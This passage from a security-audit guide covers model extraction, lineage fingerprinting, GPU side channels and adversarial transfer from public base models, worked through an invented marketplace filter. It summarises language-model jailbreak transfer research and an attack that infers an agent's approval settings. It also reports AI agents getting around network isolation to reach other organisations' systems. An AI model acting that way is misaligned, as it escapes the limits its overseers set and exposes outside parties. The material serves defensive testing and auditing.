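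OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not the full list of logits, and let users add a bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers used the bias to raise other tokens into the top five, where they could read their scores as well. Both features had ordinary uses, but together they made the attack cheap. The attack still worked with the bias alone, but it cost about ten times as much.

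OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues told them about it, but partial scores remain common. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* that ChatGPT returns probabilities for the top 20 tokens. The share of probability hidden by such a list depends on the prompt. If the visible tokens account for 93%, the user doesn't know how the other 7% is divided. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that two models giving the same visible answer can differ by as much as this hidden share, but no more.

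A model that returns only the chosen token can still leak its logits if users can add a bias to them. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic no query could reveal that amount. But computers round, and the gaps between floating-point numbers double at every power of two. Two lists of logits with identical probabilities may therefore round differently once a bias is added, and the model may choose different tokens. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used this effect to recover a pair of original logits in at most 52 queries.

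The adaptive version of the attack succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three open-source serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, all running a small Qwen model. The 52-query guarantee holds only if the model computes the same logits each time and always chooses the token with the highest logit, and if the attacker knows roughly what range the logits fall in. The tests covered only open-source software, so they do not show that any particular commercial service leaks in this way.

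The width is strong evidence about the architecture. It suggests the model's size and rules out many possible base models, but this helps an attacker only modestly. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer. The auditor should record every field in the service's answers, the number of decimal places, any bias setting and the query limits. Each type of account needs its own entry, since a business partner may receive scores that an ordinary user does not. Interfaces change, so each entry also needs a date.

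### Recognising the base model from its answers

Fine-tuning preserves many of a base model's behaviors, including some of its mistakes. A lineage test checks a service's answers for those behaviors.

Researchers have been identifying image classifiers from their outputs for several years. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) infers the base model from only the top label a service returns for specially prepared pairs of images. *FBI* (2022) uses ordinary images and can identify the model's family even when it cannot identify the exact version.

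*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the test closest to the marketplace's case. For each candidate base model, the researchers made images that look nothing like a chosen photograph but that the candidate represents internally in almost the same way. If the service treats these images like the photograph, it probably uses that candidate. The researchers built classifiers for three datasets on top of six public image models and identified the hidden model in most cases. They never named a wrong model, even when the right one was missing from the list. They estimated that preparing the images costs at most $100 per candidate.

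Their settings called for ten photographs, plus 50 prepared images per candidate. A seller with six candidates would therefore need 310 uploads, or seven accounts with 50 uploads each. Fu and colleagues accept a match only if its score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average for all the candidates. An auditor who copies this test needs at least five candidates, because with four, no score can be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

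The result may not carry over fully to the marketplace. The researchers kept the public models frozen and trained only a new classifier on top, and retraining every layer might erase some of the behavior inherited from the public model. Their services also had at least ten categories, while the marketplace's model has only "permitted" and "prohibited", which makes two images much more likely to get the same answer by chance.

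#### Lineage tests for language models

Language models are harder to compare, because two related models can phrase the same answer differently. Zhang and colleagues' method, also called Stemma, avoids this by using multiple-choice questions. It selects questions on which the base model consistently prefers the same wrong answer by a clear margin and an unrelated model does not. It then sends 40 of them to the suspect service, each with the options in four different orders.

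The choice of questions matters most for models that are similar but unrelated. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with its own fine-tuned version and with Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same developer but a separate origin. On 40 random questions, the fine-tuned version matched the base model's answer 32 times and the unrelated model matched it 21 times. On 40 questions chosen by Stemma, the counts were 39 and 10.

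The full benchmark has seven families of eight models, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and six other descendants that were trained further, merged with another model or compressed. Comparing 14 source models with every other model gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The table compares Stemma with four earlier methods. The AUC is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

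| Method | What it compares | AUC, all sources | AUC, instruction-tuned sources | Related pairs found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Patterns in answers to selected questions | 0.665 | 0.851 | 10.2% |
| LLMPrint | Preferences between pairs of tokens | 0.516 | 0.615 | 7.1% |
| Model Provenance Testing | Next-token agreement | 0.556 | 0.722 | 19.4% |
| ZeroPrint | Changes in answers when words are swapped | 0.617 | 0.775 | 19.4% |
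| Stemma | Multiple-choice answers | 0.967 | 0.970 | 87.8% |

Much of Stemma's lead comes from the format of the prompts. The original base models received plain text, while most of the suspects received a chat format, and this mismatch made the earlier methods less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text throughout, Model Provenance Testing had an AUC of 0.988, against 0.965 for Stemma. Stemma still found more of the related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate, 89.8% compared with 81.6% for the best earlier method. It also stayed accurate when the researchers changed the suspects' instructions and settings, with an AUC of 0.995 on a separate set of 1,260 pairs.

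LLMPrint did far better in its developers' tests. Hu and colleagues report that it recognised between 81% and 98% of the descendants of five base models from text answers alone, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. Their unrelated models all descended from the other base models in the study, whereas the Stemma benchmark includes three separate Qwen families as deliberately difficult cases. Those cases cannot explain the whole gap, because they make up only 96 of the 672 unrelated pairs. Even if LLMPrint had got all of them wrong, its AUC could have stayed above 0.8. The prompt formats, the mix of descendants and the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose for LLMPrint may all have contributed.

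Stemma could also be weaker on similar models than its overall score suggests. A false-positive rate of 1% allows about six mistakes in 672 pairs. If all six were among the 96 Qwen pairs, the rate for those pairs would be about 6%.

A lineage test is much more useful to an outsider who already has a short list of possible base models. Suppose they check 100 candidates, one of which is right. At Stemma's rates, they should expect 0.88 correct matches and 0.99 false ones, so a match is more likely wrong than right. With ten candidates, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.09. A licence notice or a known hidden width can therefore make a match convincing by shortening the list.

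*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ZeroPrint, explains that tests on answers are less reliable than tests on weights because much of the information about the weights is lost on the way to the output. Zhang and colleagues warn that a match is statistical evidence, not proof. The auditor should record the candidates, the questions or images, the prompt format, each candidate's score and the threshold. The test should also include a few models that closely resemble the true base model but do not descend from it.

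### Neighbours on shared hardware

Cloud customers who share a machine can sometimes learn about each other's work from small delays in their own. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reviews attacks that recovered a network's architecture from shared processor caches or from delays as a GPU switched between customers. Other attacks have recovered weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Such attacks could supply the architecture entry in a knowledge table even if no document named the architecture.

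Two studies from November 2026 cover other kinds of leaked information. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, placed the attacker and a language model on separate GPUs in the same server. Both GPUs used the same part of the server's main memory, so the language model's traffic slightly slowed the attacker's. From these delays, the attacker could tell when the model was writing, roughly how long each answer was and, for some models, whether it had refused a request.

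The attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths when the researchers set the length of each answer, but 0.71 to 0.80 when answers ended naturally. Both figures assume that the attacker could tell where one answer ended and the next began, which worked in only six of nine fresh runs on the three larger models. The attack failed when answers were a second or less apart. It detected refusals fairly well in two of three runs on Qwen2.5-14B, but not on Mistral-7B, which hardly ever refused.

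The leak also depended on how the service used memory, appearing when a model too large for its GPU kept moving data to the server's main memory. Song and colleagues then tested an unmodified production system, vLLM with LMCache, which saves intermediate results to main memory in short bursts. They tried four ways of making it leak, including a batch of 48 simultaneous requests during which traffic peaked at 8.47 GB per second. The attacker could not tell activity from idleness better than chance, with AUCs between 0.495 and 0.497. In a separate experiment with artificial traffic, nothing leaked when the average rate was below about 2 GB per second.

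Bursty traffic may not be the whole reason, because the production system and the system that leaked most clearly also ran on different servers. The 2 GB threshold comes from a single set of runs, so an auditor should treat it as a rough guide.

The marketplace's filter would be a poor target because the channel responds to data that a GPU writes to main memory, and a filter that fits on its GPU writes back little more than a decision for each photograph. The study also does not recover any model's architecture or weights.

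In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who shares a GPU with an AI agent. The attacker could tell which of two known approval settings the agent was using, such as whether it had to ask before taking an important action, with 94.17% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for each setting). The attacker had to know the tasks and try out both settings in advance. The attack also roughly tripled the agent's median response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might well notice.

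An attacker needs access to the same machine as the model to use these channels, and their inferences are uncertain unless they have studied a similar system first. The auditor should record the server type, who else may share the server, the serving software version and the average rate at which the service writes to main memory.

### Break-ins at model hubs and clouds

An attacker who breaks into a private repository or cloud storage account and copies the weights has white-box access at once, without needing any of this inference.

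An auditor needs to distinguish between demonstrated flaws, real intrusions and known theft of a model. The attack on OpenAI's interface was a demonstration carried out with permission. *PolicySniff* describes a real intrusion in 2026, which it calls OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. AI agents running with reduced safeguards in an internal security test got around their network isolation and accessed other organisations' systems. Such access does not by itself show that anyone copied a model's weights.

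The same paper describes an incident in which an agent's network filter allowed uploads to an approved service without checking whose account would receive them, so private files went to an attacker's account. A company that lets agents work on its code or models should also check for this route, since weights and configuration files could leak the same way.

The auditor should ask the hub or cloud provider for any incident notices and compare the dates with the company's access logs. A clean log is weak evidence of safety if it covers only a few weeks or leaves out some kinds of download. The record should list who can read the weights, which access keys are active, how far back the logs go and whether the provider has confirmed any theft.

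### The marketplace's audit

The table shows what the completed audit might look like for the marketplace, using invented findings. For each finding, the last column names the knowledge level that the tester needs to test. The tester can still include the stolen weights as a worst case if the report marks the theft as hypothetical.

| Channel | Finding | Certainty | Who could use it | Record kept | Level to test |
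|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence notice | Names a public ResNet-50 as the base model | Confirmed by build records | Anyone | Dated copy; build number | Base model known |
| Old public repository | A training script retrains only the last layers | Confirmed for the current version | Anyone who finds the script | Copy of the script; file history | Recipe known |
| Seller uploads | Label only; 50 per account | Confirmed by test uploads | Any seller | Sample answers; date; limits | Outsider |
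| Partner interface | Scores to six decimal places | Confirmed by test queries | Twelve business partners | Every field returned; partner list | Scores exposed |
| Lineage test | Picks ResNet-50 from six candidates | Strong; agrees with the licence notice | A seller with seven accounts | Images; all six scores; threshold | Base model known |
| Shared GPU server | Very little data written to main memory | Leak unlikely, but not tested | Another customer on the same server | Server type; software version; traffic | None added |
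| Model hub and cloud storage | One unused access key; no unknown downloads in 90 days | No known theft; earlier period unknown | Anyone who holds the key | Access list; logs; provider notices | Weights stolen (hypothetical) |

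## Testing when the public base model is known

The marketplace's licence notice names a public ResNet-50 as the filter's base model. The fine-tuned weights are still private, but any seller can download the ResNet-50, compute its gradients exactly and test changes to a photograph on it without using any uploads. How much that helps depends on how much fine-tuning changed the model.

### Why weaknesses survive fine-tuning

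An image network's early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers combine these into objects. Since most visual tasks depend on edges, fine-tuning tends to change the early layers little. Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), compared each layer's weights before and after fine-tuning in two ResNets and a vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a grid of patches. The later the layer, the more its weights had changed. If engineers retrain only the last layers, the earlier layers stay identical to those of the public model.

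Suppose the toy filter uses a public base model that turns the two inputs into two features, $h_1 = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$, and the engineers add a private last layer that computes the score $h_1 - 0.8$. A seller who knows only the base model cannot compute the score, but can look for the change that moves the features furthest. For the banned item at (0.60, 0.40), both features equal 1.0. Of the four ways to move both inputs by 0.05, two shift the features by 0.25 and the other two by only 0.11. One of the larger shifts moves the inputs to (0.55, 0.45), which lowers the score to −0.05 and gets the item through, while the other moves them to (0.65, 0.35) and raises the score to 0.45.

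Knowledge of the base model has narrowed the seller's candidates from four to two. If the filter had a hundred categories, the seller might not need to choose between the two candidates, because pushing the features far enough in almost any direction would produce some wrong answer. With only "permitted" and "prohibited", a large push can also increase the filter's confidence in the right answer, so the seller may need a second upload to try the opposite push.

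Attacks on features can also affect tasks other than classification. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked public vision models without targeting a particular task. Their attack worked against classification, captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the task

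*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples made on a pre-trained image model transfer better to that model's fine-tuned versions than examples made on other models do. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first demonstration of this kind of inheritance.

Ban and Dong removed the need to know anything about the fine-tuned model's task. Their pre-trained adversarial perturbation is a single pattern, made on the public model, that an attacker can add to any image. The attacker can prepare it before the victim begins fine-tuning. Ban and Dong optimize the pattern to make the first layers respond as strongly as possible, which obscures the useful features.

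They tested it on models fine-tuned for ten tasks, with a budget of 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13/255.

| Public base model | Average success, best earlier method | Average success, Ban and Dong's method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| Vision transformer | 77.69% | 95.30% |

The averages somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do. They count images that the model would have misclassified anyway. Ban and Dong also saved four versions of each pattern and reported the one that did best, but an attacker without access to the target could not tell which version that was. The success rate also varied widely by task, from 11.40% to 94.99% with ResNet-101.

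A tester who chooses the attack that works best on the base model may end up with a weaker attack on models fine-tuned from it. Against a ResNet-101 classifying the kind of images it was pre-trained on, the basic version of Ban and Dong's method succeeded 37.44% of the time, compared with 94.62% for the strongest earlier method. Against the fine-tuned models, the basic version did better, averaging about 67% compared with about 59% for the earlier method.

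### Setting up the test

To measure what a seller gains from knowing the base model, a tester needs surrogates that match the filter in some respects and differ in others. The table lists a small set for the marketplace, whose engineers retrained only the last layers. The tester creates adversarial examples on each surrogate, using the same images and budget each time, then submits them to the filter.

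| Attack prepared on | Base model | Layers retrained | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another public model's descendant | Different | Last layers | Public photographs of goods |
| The public ResNet-50 itself | Same | None | None |
| Fully retrained surrogate | Same | All | Public photographs of goods |
| Surrogate with the same recipe | Same | Last layers | Public photographs of goods |
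| Surrogate with unrelated data | Same | Last layers | Photographs of animals |
| The filter itself | Same | Last layers | The private photographs |

The first row is the control. Without it, the tester would learn how often attacks from the ResNet-50 succeed but not how much the licence notice helped the attacker, since attacks from another public model might have worked nearly as well. The last row is a white-box attack, which shows how much more successful attacks could become if further details leaked.

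A seller who knows the base model but not the recipe can attack the ResNet-50 directly or build surrogates of either kind. The success rate for "base model known" should therefore be that of the seller's best strategy, chosen on a separate set of images. Subtracting the control's rate gives the gain from leaking the base model. The gain from leaking the recipe is the further increase in success rate when the seller also knows which surrogate to build.

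### The Great Backbones study

Arakelyan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 352 image classifiers made from 21 public base models, or "backbones". For each base model they varied:

- the tuning mode, by retraining either every layer or only the new classification layers;
- the dataset, which was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of pet breeds or a set of flowers;
- the depth, by adding either one or three classification layers.

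That makes 16 versions of each base model. Each version was the target in turn, with the other 15 as surrogates. This gives 5,040 target-surrogate pairs across the 21 base models. The study's total of around 20,000 comparisons also counts different attacks.

The researchers then measured how far each surrogate's success rate fell below that of a white-box attack on the same target. Not knowing the tuning mode lowered the success rate most, followed by not knowing the dataset. Not knowing the number of added layers had the smallest effect. This order held for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

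The tuning mode also strongly affected how well the target resisted attack. Attacks from surrogates came close to white-box success when the engineers had retrained only the target's last layers. They did much worse when the engineers had retrained every layer, and knowing more about the tuning hardly helped. In a separate analysis, the target's tuning mode had a very strong effect on how spread out its probabilities became under attack, while the surrogate's tuning mode had no significant effect. A seller can therefore learn from the marketplace's leaked training script both which surrogate to build and that the filter is of the more vulnerable kind.

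#### Attacking the base model directly

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried skipping the surrogate. Their "backbone attack" uses PGD to push an image's features away from where they started:

$$L_B(x, \tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\left(f_B(x), f_B(\tilde{x})\right)$$

Here $f_B(x)$ is the list of features that the base model computes for the original image, $f_B(\tilde{x})$ is the list for the altered one, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The loss is zero when the directions match and grows as they separate. The attack begins with a small random change because the gradient is zero at the original image and gives no direction to follow.

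This simple attack beat attacks built on almost all the surrogates and came close to the white-box success rate, whichever layers the engineers had retrained. It did so even though the surrogates contain extra information about the target. One likely reason is that fine-tuning moves each model away from the base in a different direction. A fully retrained surrogate is therefore two rounds of changes away from the target, while the base model is only one.

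A further experiment compared the backbone attack with an attack by someone who knew every detail of the tuning but lacked the target's weights. The backbone attack did at least as well on average, and Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that having the base model's weights is as useful as having all the other information. The experiment does not quite support this, because both attackers had the base model's weights. The second attacker's surrogates came from the same base model as the targets and differed from them only in batch size (the number of images processed in each training step). The result does suggest that once an attacker has those weights, building a perfectly matched surrogate may add little.

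#### What the study leaves open

All the surrogates came from the same base model, so the study has no control like the one in the marketplace's test. Its results show which tuning details are more valuable to an attacker, but not how much an attacker gains by learning the name of the base model.

Its comparison with black-box attacks is also lopsided, because the black-box attacker had only 10 queries per image and such attacks usually need at least 1,000. The paper nevertheless describes the black-box method as strong and its query budget as sizeable. The comparison roughly fits a seller limited to 50 uploads, but not an attacker with no query cap.

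The study shows its main comparisons as charts and gives exact figures only for attack success rates averaged across all the surrogates. On CIFAR-100, these averages ranged from 64% to 85% for 16 of the base models. They were about 98% to 99% for the other five, which were trained to colour greyscale photographs. The study counts a classifier's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, so rates that high may be due as much to inaccurate classifiers as to the attack. The averages for flowers and pets were much lower, at 25% to 50%.

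### When inheritance weakens

How vulnerable a fine-tuned model is to attacks prepared on its base model depends strongly on its task. In *Merge Now, Regret Later*, Gangwal and Sharma (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions, for seven tasks. They then prepared untargeted attacks on the original CLIP and tried them on each fine-tuned version. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's answer, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate the success rates. NI-FGSM, a variant of PGD designed for transfer, carries some of each step's direction over into the next. The second column gives each model's accuracy gain from fine-tuning, in percentage points.

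| Task | Accuracy gained | Success with PGD | Success with NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 18.0 | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Aerial scenes | 35.3 | 30.3% | 69.8% |
| Textures | 35.4 | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 51.4 | 1.5% | 21.4% |
| Land use from satellites | 54.4 | 36.7% | 69.2% |
| House numbers | 65.8 | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Traffic signs | 66.1 | 6.3% | 30.5% |

The attacks transferred best to the car classifier, which had improved least, and worst to the models that classify digits and signs. This fits the idea that a model inherits less from its base model when it has more to learn, but seven tasks are too few to be sure, and they differ in other ways.

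The choice of attack mattered nearly as much. When the researchers replaced PGD with NI-FGSM, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 21.4% on the digits and nearly doubled on the satellite images. Both methods target the base model's final output. Ban and Dong's results suggest that an attack on its early features might transfer better to the fine-tuned model, so a low success rate with PGD alone is poor evidence that a fine-tuned model no longer shares its base model's weaknesses.

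#### Heavier tuning

Retraining every layer protected Arakelyan and colleagues' models against surrogates, but longer fine-tuning can also make a model less robust. Ban and Dong fine-tuned a model on STL10, a set of everyday photographs, and tested it after each pass through the training data. After five passes, it correctly classified 95.38% of ordinary images and 55.02% of attacked ones. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on ordinary images but fallen to 28.96% on attacked ones. Engineers who stop training when ordinary accuracy peaks would have chosen the less robust version. A tester should therefore keep a few earlier versions of the model and test those too.

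#### Robust tuning

Engineers usually cannot change how the base model was pre-trained, but they have its weights and can also use adversarial training when they fine-tune it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes tuning a public model once so that it stays robust across many later tasks, without losing accuracy on ordinary images or needing outside data.

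If the engineers then publish the robust model, or start from one that is already public, attackers can use it too. *Defense That Attacks* trained 36 architectures adversarially and found that their adversarial examples transferred to other adversarially trained models significantly better than examples made on normally trained models did. Mądry and colleagues' tests, which also used adversarially trained targets, showed the same pattern. A test of a robustly tuned service needs at least one robustly tuned surrogate, or the service will look safer than it is.

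#### Targeted attacks

When Gangwal and Sharma tried to force a particular wrong answer, targeted attacks prepared on the original CLIP succeeded against the fine-tuned models at most 0.11% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% when the attacker had the fine-tuned weights. Newer methods may do better. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes one that aims for a chosen answer using only the public model. The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks doesn't protect the marketplace, because its filter has only two answers and therefore only one wrong answer to aim for.

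### Merged models

Some developers merge the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model, so that they do not have to collect all the training data and train a new one. A marketplace could merge separate detectors for weapons, drugs and counterfeit goods this way if they were all fine-tuned from the same base model.

The simplest method is to average the weights. If $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights and $\tau_t$ is the change that fine-tuning made for task $t$, the average of $T$ models is:

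$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau_t$$

Averaging shrinks the changes fine-tuning made to each model to a fraction of their original size but keeps the base model's weights in full. An averaged model should therefore regain some of the weaknesses that fine-tuning had removed, and Gangwal and Sharma's results support this. The table gives success rates for NI-FGSM against the averaged model. The last column uses a version of CLIP with a different architecture, so the difference between the two columns estimates the gain from knowing the right base model.

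| Task | Attack from the model's own base | Attack from a different CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 92.2% | 35.7% |
| Aerial scenes | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| Textures | 71.3% | 41.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.0% | 20.2% |
| Land use from satellites | 79.8% | 64.4% |
| House numbers | 65.1% | 43.6% |
| Traffic signs | 74.8% | 55.2% |
| Average | 76.3% | 44.0% |

Using the right base model raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 32 percentage points, ranging from 15 for the satellite images to 56 for the cars. Merging also undid most of the protection the digit classifier had gained from fine-tuning. Attacks from the original CLIP changed 21.4% of the classifier's answers before merging and 72.0% afterwards.

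An attacker may be able to download one of the merged model's parents instead, since developers often take those from public sites too. Attacks prepared on the parent for the relevant task succeeded against the averaged model 84% to 99% of the time. The audit should therefore list every public model that went into a merge, not only their common base.

Gangwal and Sharma compared eight merging methods and found that averaging was the most vulnerable and the least accurate. More accurate methods were also vulnerable. One technique adjusts the merged model's features to resemble those of each parent. On the satellite images, it lowered the success rate of attacks built on the base model from 79.8% to 69.8%, but raised the rate for attacks built on the parent from 91.7% to 98.5%. A tester who used only the base model as a surrogate would have recorded an improvement in robustness.

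The paper's plain success rates are a better guide than its headline figure, a relative success rate of over 95%. The relative rate is the success rate on the merged models divided by the success rate on the surrogate, the original CLIP. For the textures, the attack changed only 32.7% of CLIP's answers, which produced a relative rate of 194% and raised the average.

### Language models

Tan and colleagues studied language-model jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to make a safety-trained model give answers it should refuse. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. The attacker had the public model but could not query the fine-tuned versions or see their training data. A prompt counted as transferring only if it worked on both the model used to prepare it and the fine-tuned target.

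With an established attack method, prompts prepared on a model's own base transferred significantly better than prompts from unrelated bases in all eight families tested. Depending on the family, they were still about a third to just over half as successful as prompts prepared with the target's weights. For descendants of Llama-2-7B, the average success rate was 24.4% with the base and 47.4% with the target's weights.

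The researchers also designed a stronger method, which succeeded 62.6% to 89.0% of the time when it used the matching base model. It often beat established methods that had full access to the target. This does not show that the public model is more useful than the private one, because anyone with the private weights could adapt the same method to them.

With the stronger method, the choice of base model mattered less. Many attacks from unrelated bases succeeded more than 60% of the time. The matching base never exceeded 83% on the same set of targets, so its advantage over those attacks was at most 23 points. Prompts prepared on Qwen-7B even worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. But attacks from Llama-2-13B averaged only about 37% on other families. A tester who tried a single unrelated base could therefore easily overestimate or underestimate the gain from leakage.

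The explanation based on early layers does not seem to carry over to language models. Tan and colleagues compared the layers of Llama-2-7B before and after fine-tuning and found no group that had clearly stayed the same. Ban and Dong's method, adapted to text, rarely worked. The inherited weakness showed up instead in the internal states of later layers. From the base model's middle layers onwards, a simple classifier could predict with about 75% accuracy or better whether a successful prompt would also work on a fine-tuned version the classifier had not seen.

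The fine-tuning was light, with a single pass through each dataset, and left the models' ordinary refusals almost intact. Tan and colleagues report that results changed little when they varied the number of passes and the size of the training steps. Further training on human preferences, a common way to make models safer, lowered the success rate by only 5 to 13 points.

#### A defence that changes the starting point

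Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences on four of the model families. With no defence, 67% to 89% of the attacks got through. The best existing defence still let 47% to 67% through, while the team's own defence, PGP-Guard, let through between 18% and 31%.

PGP-Guard changes the public model before fine-tuning begins. The owner secretly shuffles the units inside each layer, along with their connections, then multiplies some of the weights by random factors and divides the matching weights by the same factors. These changes cancel out, so the altered model gives the same answers as the public one. The owner then fine-tunes the altered copy, so an attacker who downloads the public model no longer has the exact starting point. The researchers saw no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

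The reason this works is not obvious. Before fine-tuning, the altered model behaves identically to the public one, so every prompt that fools the public model also fools the altered one. Shuffling should make no difference after fine-tuning either, apart from rounding, because standard training updates a unit the same way wherever it sits. Scaling does affect training, since a step of a given size is proportionally smaller for an enlarged weight and larger for its reduced partner. The protection therefore probably comes from the scaling, and its strength may depend on how the owner fine-tunes. Anyone who adopts the method should measure transfer again on their own model.

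The defence also depends on keeping the altered weights private. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained them could approximate the secret changes. Without the weights, an attacker can only guess. In ten attempts per model at about 12 GPU-hours each, the best random guess reached an average success rate of 29.9%, about the same as the rate that remained with the defence in place.

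### Weaknesses that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can also introduce weaknesses that the base model never had. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model fine-tuned from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classifies ordinary PowerShell commands better than Llama does. But when someone rewrites the commands without changing what they do, it misses some that Llama catches.

The part of the network that decides whether a command is dangerous comes from Llama. Fine-tuning made it rely more heavily on particular words as signs of danger, so it works well when a command contains those words but fails when a command expresses the same action in different words. Accuracy on held-out commands from the same source does not reveal the problem, because those commands contain the familiar words.

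Attacks prepared on the base model would miss such a weakness, since the base model does not share it. A tester can look for it by giving both models the same rewritten inputs and checking where only the fine-tuned one fails. An image filter could develop a similar shortcut if most of the banned knives in its private training photographs lay on a wooden table. The marketplace's tester should therefore also test the filter on photographs of prohibited goods in new settings, without adversarial changes.

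## Testing when the architecture or some of the weights have leaked

An attacker who knows the base model has both the architecture and a full set of starting weights. Other leaks reveal less. A configuration file can show how a model's layers are arranged but none of its weights, and an incomplete backup or a shared machine can expose some of the weights but not all. To measure how much such a leak helps an attacker, a tester needs surrogates that share with the target exactly what leaked.

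### Architecture alone

Suppose the marketplace had published no licence notice, and sellers had learned only that the filter is a ResNet-50. The tester could prepare attacks on these surrogates, using the same public photographs to train all of them:

| Surrogate | Architecture | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained from scratch | Same as the filter | Random |
| Other designs trained from scratch | Different | Random |
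| ResNet-50 from another publisher | Same | Public, but unrelated to the filter |
| The filter's own base model | Same | The ones the engineers started from |

The difference in attack success between the first two rows shows how much the leaked architecture helps the attacker. The third row is what a seller would probably do in practice, since downloading a ResNet-50 is much easier than training one. The last row belongs to the test for a known base model, because counting it here would attribute successes to the architecture that came from shared weights.

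The second row should be as strong as the tester can make it. An outsider with ten likely architectures can try several and keep the best, so the fair comparison is with the best alternative, not the average. The tester should also train each architecture more than once, because attacks can transfer better from one network than from another with the same architecture.

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) includes a control of this kind. The researchers extracted the architecture of a model on an edge device, meaning hardware that its user holds instead of a server in a data centre. They then prepared attacks on groups of four substitute models. The attacks succeeded:

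- 14.6% of the time with a mixture of designs;
- 18.1% with VGG networks;
- 25.5% with DenseNets;
- 43% with ResNets, the target's own family;
- 75.9% with the extracted architecture.

Knowing the family therefore added about 18 percentage points over the best wrong guess, and knowing the exact architecture added another 33. Attackers often combine surrogates to improve transfer, but the mixture did worst here, so a tester should not assume that a mixed group is the strongest control.

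### Why Energon's 93% does not settle the matter

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) inferred model architectures from a GPU's power use and temperature. Customers who rent separate slices of one GPU can often read both with ordinary monitoring tools. The sensors are on the physical card, which all the slices share, so one customer's readings also reflect other customers' work.

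The researchers trained a classifier on power and temperature recordings of transformers, using 100 two-minute recordings per model. Among eight public vision transformers, it identified the developer with 84.75% accuracy on average. Within each family that had more than one candidate, it always found the right number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate one part of the input to another. The researchers then used the architectural details to build substitutes for two of Google's vision transformers and prepared attacks on them.

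| Target | One-step gradient attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Google's base-sized transformer | 83.38% | 94.87% |
| Google's large transformer | 98.63% | 98.63% |

The average of about 93% does not measure how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker. Both targets are public models, so anyone who recognises one can download its exact weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not report how they trained the substitutes or whether they started from those weights. If they did, the test was close to a white-box attack. They also give no perturbation budget and did not try a substitute with a different architecture. Even if they trained the substitutes from scratch, a badly matched one might have done nearly as well with a generous budget.

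The identification results are more useful, although the classifier only had to choose among models it had already seen. A provider that lets customers read these sensors may be helping them narrow down a neighbour's architecture. The filter would probably be harder to identify than a transformer, because when the researchers recorded a small convolutional network, the same broad type as ResNet-50, its power use stayed flat and showed no distinctive pattern. NVIDIA told them that operators should disable these readings in security-sensitive settings, including GPUs divided between customers. The marketplace's auditor can use an ordinary account to check whether the readings are disabled. Timing channels between customers, covered in the audit, could supply the same entry in the knowledge table.

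### Attacks on running cost

A leaked architecture can also help an attacker make a service slow or expensive to run. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies services that chain several models together. In one, a detector finds people and cars in a traffic picture, then sends each person to a face-recognition model and each car to a licence-plate model. Processing a car takes about 332 billion calculations, and processing a person takes about 10 billion. An attacker can look up both figures in public model specifications, then alter the picture so that the detector reports hundreds of cars that are not there.

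With full access to five such services, the attack multiplied the computing work by 329 to 2,407. When the researchers prepared it on a surrogate detector and transferred it to two others, it multiplied the work by 3.6 to 58.3. The researchers built the five services from models with untrained weights, so these figures don't measure the performance of finished products.

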